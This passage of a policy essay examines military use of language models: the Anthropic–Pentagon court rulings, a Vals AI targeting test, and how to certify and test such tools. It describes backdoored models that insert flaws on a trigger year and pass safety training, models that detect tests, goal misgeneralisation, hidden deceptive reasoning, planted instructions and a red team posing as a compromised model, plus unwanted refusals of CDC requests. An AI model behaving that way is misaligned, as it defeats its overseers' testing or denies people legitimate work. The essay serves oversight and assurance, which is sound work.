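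Lin's final ruling, on August 27, was almost entirely in Anthropic's favor. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded its legal authority. She noted that the Pentagon had worked under the same two exclusions for two years, had granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and had raised no supply chain concern until the dispute became public. Government agencies had also kept working with the company on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity. She did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude and wrote that it was free to choose its AI supplier.

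On September 25, the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority acknowledged that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but did not think the advocacy had caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for limits since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million and acted against it only once it refused the clause.

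The two courts drew opposite conclusions from largely the same events. Lin gave weight to Michael's memo, which cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen. Katsas gave weight to the timing, but the refusal of the contract clause and Amodei's public statement about it both came on February 26, so the timing alone can't show which was the motive. The memo is better evidence of motive, and it mentions both.

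Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Legal commentators writing for Lawfare saw some merit in the petition. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on November 20, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

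### The supplier as a reliability risk

The Pentagon's main argument concerned a different kind of reliability from the one Khlaaf has in mind. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. According to media reports in the court record, this was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the company suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

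The evidence before Judge Lin did not support the fear that Anthropic could sabotage its model in the middle of an operation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has it, and that a deployed model does not change by itself. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

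The Washington majority instead considered future versions of Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". Under the 2018 law as the majority interpreted it, a risk exists if any person may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, and the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" and making important operations fail.

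Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, made a similar argument after Lin's ruling. He wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a critical supplier creates "operational uncertainty" if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

A safety engineer would agree that an unexpected refusal is a hazard, since it could cause the crew at the air base to miss a warning. The one real example of unwanted refusals on record is from 2025, when a commercial version of Claude turned down some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that anyone at the agency thought it was deliberate.

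The engineer would then estimate how likely the hazard is and look for a way to reduce it. Refusals are easier to test for than wrong answers, because a tester only has to see whether the model answered. By the 3/*p* rule, about 3,000 legitimate requests without a refusal would show that the refusal rate for requests of that kind is below one in 1,000. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already evaluate each new Claude model before they approve it, and the Pentagon could keep the old version until the new one passes. Such tests could miss behavior that appears only under rare conditions, as Michael feared when he wrote of hidden biases, but every supplier's models have that problem. Lin found nothing in the record to explain why testing would not be enough. The Washington majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining each use of Claude.

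OpenAI's arrangement gives the supplier more power to interfere than Anthropic's did. Anthropic supplied a fixed model that it could no longer change, whereas OpenAI runs the service on remote servers, updates the classifiers and has full discretion over the safety stack. If the risk is that a supplier can change a model's limits, the Pentagon accepted more of it from OpenAI. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to the clause on lawful purposes, so the Pentagon seems to have judged the supplier's willingness rather than its technical power. A commander might reasonably care about willingness, but a limit written into a contract is easier to plan around than a filter that the supplier can change overnight.

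Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, objected to the majority's interpretation of "manipulate". She thought the word meant intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, because the law lists it with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She did not think Congress had meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

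If the ruling stands, it could discourage developers across the industry from making promises about how their models will be used. A developer that thinks its model is too unreliable for a task would risk exclusion if it wrote that into a contract and insisted on it. Neither lawsuit depended on whether Anthropic was right that Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons, because the judges were deciding how far the government could go in punishing a supplier for its restrictions or its speech.

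### Google and xAI

Much less is public about the terms that Google and xAI accepted. Hegseth's January memo required "any lawful use" language in every new AI contract, which would include theirs. He also told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns and would never hold a "veto power" over the Pentagon. These statements suggest that both companies accepted or would accept the clause, but they don't show whether either obtained exceptions like OpenAI's. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all developers, but that is not evidence that any other company received them.

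### Whether public models refuse to find targets

On November 17, 2026, Vals AI published a test of whether leading AI models refuse to help find people and targets. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov tested models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two Chinese models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They used the commercial versions, not the ones governments use under separate agreements.

The researchers set up three kinds of task:

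- Drone footage: models marked targets in pictures from attack and observation drones over a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. The researchers built it as a 3D scene with soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics.
- Battlefield survey: models reported whether people were visible below a drone. A strike followed each positive report, and the model then saw the aftermath. In one version, the model also chose where the drone flew next.
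- Satellite images: models marked and ranked targets in real images of the area in Minab where a school stands next to a military complex.

Models usually complied, the researchers could generally get around refusals, and no classifier blocked a request. Most models continued the survey after seeing casualties. In one run, GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations on the map and received pictures of the aftermath after 20 of its reports. Models often marked civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers as targets, and many marked the school in Minab.

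Vals AI concludes that the safeguards are insufficient, especially against armed groups that aren't part of a state. Its evidence supports this well for the promise that models will refuse certain requests, at least for the kinds of request it tested. It did not ask the models to decide on strikes, which models typically refuse to do. It also did not measure targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of war or performance in real military workflows, and most of the drone pictures were artificial. The results therefore don't give an error rate for Maven or for OpenAI's classified service.

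The tests bear on two of OpenAI's claims. In a simulation, a commercial model running on remote servers chose where a drone flew next and reported people who were then attacked, so cloud deployment alone does not keep a model out of such a system. The classifiers on the commercial versions also let every request through. OpenAI may run stricter ones for the Pentagon, but the Pentagon wants models that refuse less.

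Vals AI calls for new safeguards and alignment training, which could make it harder for a militia to use a commercial model for targeting. An army with legitimate access would instead need a model that recognizes ambulances and schools, and a measurement of how often the model fails to do so. If the model refused a request, its analysts would just switch to another tool.

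## Whether a general-purpose model can be certified for a military task

Certifying a system means officially confirming that it meets stated requirements for a stated use. Khlaaf and Myers West base much of their case on the point that no one can measure how often a model mistakes a school for a barracks until someone decides which images it will see, who will use its answers and what they will do with them. In their view, a foundation model can't be certified because it comes without a stated use.

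### The comparison with aircraft

Khlaaf and Myers West use aviation as their comparison. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each aircraft design separately, and the certificate covers every aircraft the company builds to that design, within limits such as a maximum weight.

Khlaaf and Myers West are right that scores on general benchmarks prove nothing about targeting, and a buyer can't get a failure rate from them. The scores can still help the buyer decide which models to test first, because a model that reasons and translates better overall will probably do better on intercepted messages too.

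Aviation also shows that a general-purpose part can hold a certificate. The FAA certifies engines separately, and a manufacturer may sell the same engine for several kinds of aircraft, though each aircraft's manufacturer must still show that the whole plane is safe with that engine. This works because an engine has an exact specification, including how much thrust it delivers and under what conditions. Nobody has written a comparable specification for a language model, whose answer depends on the wording of the request and can vary even when the wording doesn't. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that this unpredictability, combined with training for general tasks, creates more risks than testers can handle.

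### What ordinary tests can miss

Alignment researchers can accept all of this and still doubt that conventional testing is enough. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, makes that case to defense officials. One of its examples is the Patriot battery whose timing error let a Scud missile through in 1991, killing 28 American soldiers. Engineers can trace such an error through the code, but they can't do the same with a neural network, whose behavior comes from as many as trillions of numbers learned in training.

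CNAS distinguishes misalignment from ordinary unreliability. An unreliable model becomes more reliable as its abilities improve, but a model that has learned the wrong goal gets better at pursuing that goal. It may also pass its tests, because the wrong goal can produce right answers under test conditions. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on game levels where a coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right edge. If every missile launcher in a program's training pictures stood on a dirt road, the program could likewise learn to look for dirt roads. Khlaaf gives a similar warning about tasks unlike those in a model's training data.

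Other failures have no close counterpart in older equipment. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained models to have backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only after a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and further safety training did not remove the backdoors. If an enemy planted a backdoor whose trigger occurs in one intelligence report in a million, a test with 1,000 reports would have about a 0.1 percent chance of triggering it.

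Models can also detect when they are being tested. On some alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. The model misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it associated with this awareness. This undermines the 3/*p* rule, which assumes that a system behaves the same way in trials as in use. If a model behaves well because it detects the testing, 300 clean trials prove little about how it will behave in military use.

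In April 2025 Khlaaf and Myers West dismissed concerns of this kind as speculative. That view is harder to defend now that researchers have produced the behavior in experiments and counted how often it occurs. CNAS concedes that some of the scenarios are contrived, that models in actual use have so far misbehaved less severely, and that there has been little research on whether a military setting changes a model's tendencies. The experiments do not provide an error rate for any military task, but they give testers a reason to doubt that a good result will hold in the field. Engineers would record that reason in a safety case as a possible defeater.

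Standard procurement practice could make deceptive models harder to detect. Inspectors normally reject a part with a visible fault. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes reveals an intention to deceive. CNAS warns that if the Pentagon rejected every model that produced such text, developers would have an incentive to train models not to produce it, and the intention might remain.

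CNAS recommends that agencies build test environments that closely imitate real national security systems and consider buying models from at least two independent developers, so that one model can check another. It wants red teams to act as a model working against its operators, with the access such a model would have, to see whether the safeguards catch them. It also calls for federal funding of alignment research, more independent evaluators, and cryptographic methods that would let developers prove how they trained a model without revealing trade secrets.

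Khlaaf and Myers West could support much of this, since they also object to taking developers at their word. They would have more trouble with the emergency plan, in which the government would keep cleared experts on standby through its contracts with AI developers, because those experts might have to judge their own employers' products.

### Certifying the application

One compromise is to certify a tool with a defined job and treat the model as one part of it. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in critical computer systems, give the engineering rationale in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). Classical assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for AI. They therefore want to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that guard it, some of which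 engineers can verify by conventional means.

The transponder interlock on the anti-drone gun is a guard of this kind. A guard on a targeting tool could block any nomination within 200 meters of a school on a current map. It would need no AI but would be only as reliable as the map. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many guards have to perceive their surroundings, which usually requires AI. For those, they suggest using several different systems together and narrowing the conditions in which each has to work.

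In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Ibrahim Habli, Richard Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose a way to write a safety case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy. An integrated case connects the social, ethical and technical arguments so that readers can trace them, and a grounded case follows established safety practice, including attention to context. The safety case covers a foundation model as part of a larger system, along with any new hazards its abilities create, so it can include evidence from alignment research.

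Khlaaf and Myers West object in a footnote that this work lacks concrete risk thresholds and leaves "AI advisors" to decide how much risk is acceptable. Concrete thresholds are a lot to expect from a general method, since MIL-STD-882E also lets each program choose its own numbers. The objection about who decides is more serious, but the Pentagon could address it with its existing procedure, in which a designated official accepts the risk in writing. Khlaaf and Myers West write that assessments must cover specific uses or a range of thresholds, so they appear to have no objection in principle to certifying an application.

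### A tool that ranks intelligence reports

Suppose a military command receives 2,000 intelligence reports a day and has one analyst, who can read 200. A language model scores every report for urgency, and the analyst reads the 200 with the highest scores. The model's stated use is to find warnings of attacks on the command's bases, which appear in one report a day on average.

Engineers would start with the hazards:

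- The model ranks a genuine warning too low, and nobody reads it in time.
- An enemy floods the system with alarming false reports, or plants a document with hidden instructions to the model.
- The model refuses to score a report because its content is violent, and the report drops out of the ranking.
- Staff begin to use the ranking to assemble target files, and a report that a building is now a school ends up among the 1,800 that nobody reads.

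The refusals are easy to handle because the software can put unscored reports at the top. Target files are outside the stated use, so the certificate would have to forbid them.

Suppose the responsible official wants the chance that a missed warning leads to deaths to stay below 1 in 1,000 per year. Suppose also that only one missed warning in 100 leads to deaths, because other sources and the base's defenses usually prevent them. If the model misses 1 percent of warnings, it will miss between three and four a year, and the chance of deaths will be about 3.7 percent a year. That risk would be High under MIL-STD-882E. To meet the official's threshold, the model could miss at most one warning in 3,650. By the 3/*p* rule, testers would need almost 11,000 genuine warnings without a miss, and that many would take 30 years to arrive.

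The command could make the problem manageable by adding a simple rule that sends the analyst every report that mentions one of its bases or units, whatever the model's score. If the rule catches nine out of ten warnings that the model misses, the model can miss up to one warning in 365, and a test on about 1,100 warnings without a miss is enough. Testers would also have to try the rule on about 30 warnings that a model had missed, and it would have to catch them all.

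An army might find 1,100 old warnings in its archives, but archives tend to label reports as warnings when somebody noticed them. Testers would need to work backward from past attacks to find warnings that everybody overlooked. They would have to exclude any report the developer used for fine-tuning. They would also need separate results for each language and source, tests with garbled and planted reports, and a trial in which analysts use the tool during normal shifts.

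To test for hidden behavior, a red team could play a compromised model that tries to bury one report. If the analyst also reads a random 20 of the 1,800 low-ranked reports each day, the chance of finding the buried one is about 1 percent. Random checks would therefore reveal a general decline in quality but would rarely catch targeted sabotage. A better defense would be to have a second developer's model score the same reports and have the analyst read any report where the two models' scores differ sharply.

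The checker should be a test office that answers to neither the developer nor the command that wants the tool. It would keep the archive secret, run the trials and report to the official who accepts the remaining risk.

When the developer releases a new version of the model, part of this work becomes void.

| Part of the safety case | After a model update |
|---|---|
| Hazards and threshold | Still valid, unless the new version can do more, such as act on reports by itself |
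| Result on the 1,100 warnings | Void; testers run the archive again |
| Share of missed warnings that the rule catches | Void, because the new model may miss different ones |
| Trial with analysts | Void in principle; a shorter repeat may be enough if the rankings barely changed |
| Tests for hidden behavior | Void, because new training can introduce new behavior |

A change of prompt, region or language would also require new tests, and so would cutting the analyst's list from 200 reports to 100.

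A computer could rerun the archive in hours, while a new trial with analysts might take weeks. A program could therefore test new models and still meet Hegseth's requirement that troops get them within 30 days of release, provided the archive and the test staff already exist. Without them, it can meet the deadline only by skipping the tests. Pressure to meet the deadline will probably grow, because the January 2026 strategy makes delivery within 30 days a primary criterion for future purchases, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

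### Who would do the testing

The Pentagon has lost testers while its use of AI has grown. It replaced Task Force Lima with a cell for fast experimentation and shrank the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an independent office that oversees whether weapons work under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered that office cut from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. He projected savings of $300 million a year and said the changes would improve readiness. Staffing later partly recovered.

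In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects of cutting the Pentagon's testing office from 126 people to 30. The testing office had 173 weapon programs to oversee, so the cuts raised the load from fewer than two programs per person to almost six. Staff told the auditors that they had more programs than before, or programs in fields they did not know, and that the loss of expertise raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. These are the opinions of people whose office had just shrunk, but the auditors also concluded that the cuts limited the depth and breadth of oversight. A language model that only sorts intelligence might never be put on the testing office's oversight list.

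Another small team oversees responsible AI, the Pentagon's term for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. By February 2026 the team had filled three of its 10 authorized posts, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October, reports that the department counted 378 uses of AI that same month. That is 126 uses per team member. In May the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI vendors on its most classified networks from one to eight without adding evaluation staff or infrastructure to match, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. The center that specializes in protecting civilians had meanwhile shrunk to nine people.

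The government's written policy has moved closer to the critics' position. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI in national security. It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", a definition a safety engineer could accept. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially change a system troops depend on without the government's approval. This would help testers, because they would know about any update that invalidates their results. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress pays for it, and gave officials until October 3 to submit standard testing methods, some of which may stay classified.

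Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and provides no money for it. The objection is slightly too strong, because the memorandum does assign the testing methods to the secretary of war, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and to the director of national intelligence. But writing a method is much less work than testing hundreds of applications with it. Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, praises the new standard in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which pairs his essay with one by the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz. He adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and he wants Congress to write the assurance rules into law and fund independent evaluation.

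According to CNAS, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop standard frameworks for assessing AI models. It also requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before buying them, including commercial models for classified networks. The Pentagon's new board for removing barriers can't waive these requirements because they are in a statute.

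The next defense bill was unfinished in mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that the full House had passed one version and the Senate Armed Services Committee another. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that rules on AI and autonomous weapons had cleared a Senate panel. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* argued that the final bill should include robust protections for safety, ethics and legal obligations.

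### The case for speed

Pentagon leaders regard delay as a danger in itself. Hegseth called the barriers he promised to blow up, including testing, "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Shoker and Dorsey report him as saying this about safety and legal practices, which makes his remark sound harsher than it was. Testifying on the Pentagon's AI office in May, Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee that the war on Iran was proving the power of AI-enabled warfare and that the remaining question was how to extend it to more than three million users.

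The tool that ranks reports provides the best argument for this attitude. An analyst who picked 200 of the 2,000 reports at random would find only one in ten of the warnings. Real analysts do better because they sort by source and subject. Still, a model that misses 1 percent of the warnings could easily save lives, even though MIL-STD-882E would rate its risk High. An official could reasonably accept that risk, since analysts would miss more warnings during each month of testing. CNAS notes that China's military is also trying to integrate language models into its command and intelligence systems.

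This argument depends on knowing that the model misses 1 percent rather than 40 percent. The war showed that AI can help produce targets very quickly, but without published error rates it doesn't show whether the technology works. Kane and Chaudhry welcome the removal of many old barriers, which they consider long overdue, but argue that rushed evaluation is self-defeating because troops learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then stop using it. They add that by mid-August the Pentagon had missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and had not commented on their status.

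Anthropic's offer of joint research on reliability would have addressed part of this gap. The company knows how its models fail, and the Pentagon has the classified data and analysts needed for a realistic test. Together they could have produced the archive and the error rates for a tool like the one above. An independent office would still have had to run the final trials, because Anthropic would have been studying its own product. The June memorandum has since directed agencies to prioritize research on reliability and robustness, which is close to what Anthropic proposed. But it also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which makes a partnership with Anthropic unlikely while the dispute lasts.

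### Proof before use

Shoker and Dorsey argue that a state should have to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law of war, and that companies should give the state the information it needs to do so. This would reverse the burden of proof. At present, once a state has used a system, outsiders have to show that it did harm.

The cost of certification is easier to estimate than the benefit. If certifying one application takes five people three months, certifying all 378 uses would take about 470 person-years, or roughly $120 million at $250,000 per person-year. That is less than half the annual savings Hegseth projected from shrinking the testing office. Many of the uses probably can't hurt anyone, and if only a tenth come near a decision to strike, certifying those would cost about $12 million. Model updates would add to the cost several times a year. The estimate excludes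 what troops would lose while waiting for certification, which could outweigh the expense in a war.

Khlaaf and Myers West want bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and the judiciary to set acceptable levels of risk, a process they acknowledge "can take years or decades". Their paper does not call for a moratorium, although the AI Now Institute sees a strong case for one. But barring militaries from using a model until such a body had finished its work would have much the same effect. The Pentagon's existing rules offer a faster route, because a designated official can set a threshold for one application now and a public body can revise it later. That would leave the public out of the first decision, which Khlaaf and Myers West object to, but it would still require someone to put a numerical threshold in writing and sign it.

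A moratorium limited to targeting would be easier to defend than one on all military AI, because targeting errors kill people directly, unlike mistakes in a travel claim. Supporters of rapid adoption could answer that an enemy would not observe the same pause. That objection has some force for defensive systems that must react in seconds, but less for a list of buildings that analysts could check over several days.

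Secrecy makes proof harder but not impossible. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that military classification hides how armies use AI while corporate secrecy hides how companies built it, so nobody outside can check either. Testers with security clearances can get around military classification, and the Pentagon already employs some. But they need secure rooms, and GAO found that cuts to secure workspace had hampered the testing office's oversight of classified work. The cryptographic methods that CNAS recommends might get around corporate secrecy.

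Shoker and Dorsey want enough transparency for public scrutiny, but an army has good reason to hide the conditions in which its software fails, because an enemy would try to create them. A test office could publish whether a tool met its threshold without disclosing those conditions. The law already requires something similar for weapons. When a report by the testing office is classified, the director must give Congress an unclassified version at the same time, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

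By August 2026 the testing office had removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). In the letter, which responded to the removal, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross told Hegseth that one of the office's most important functions is to be open about whether major weapons are safe and effective.
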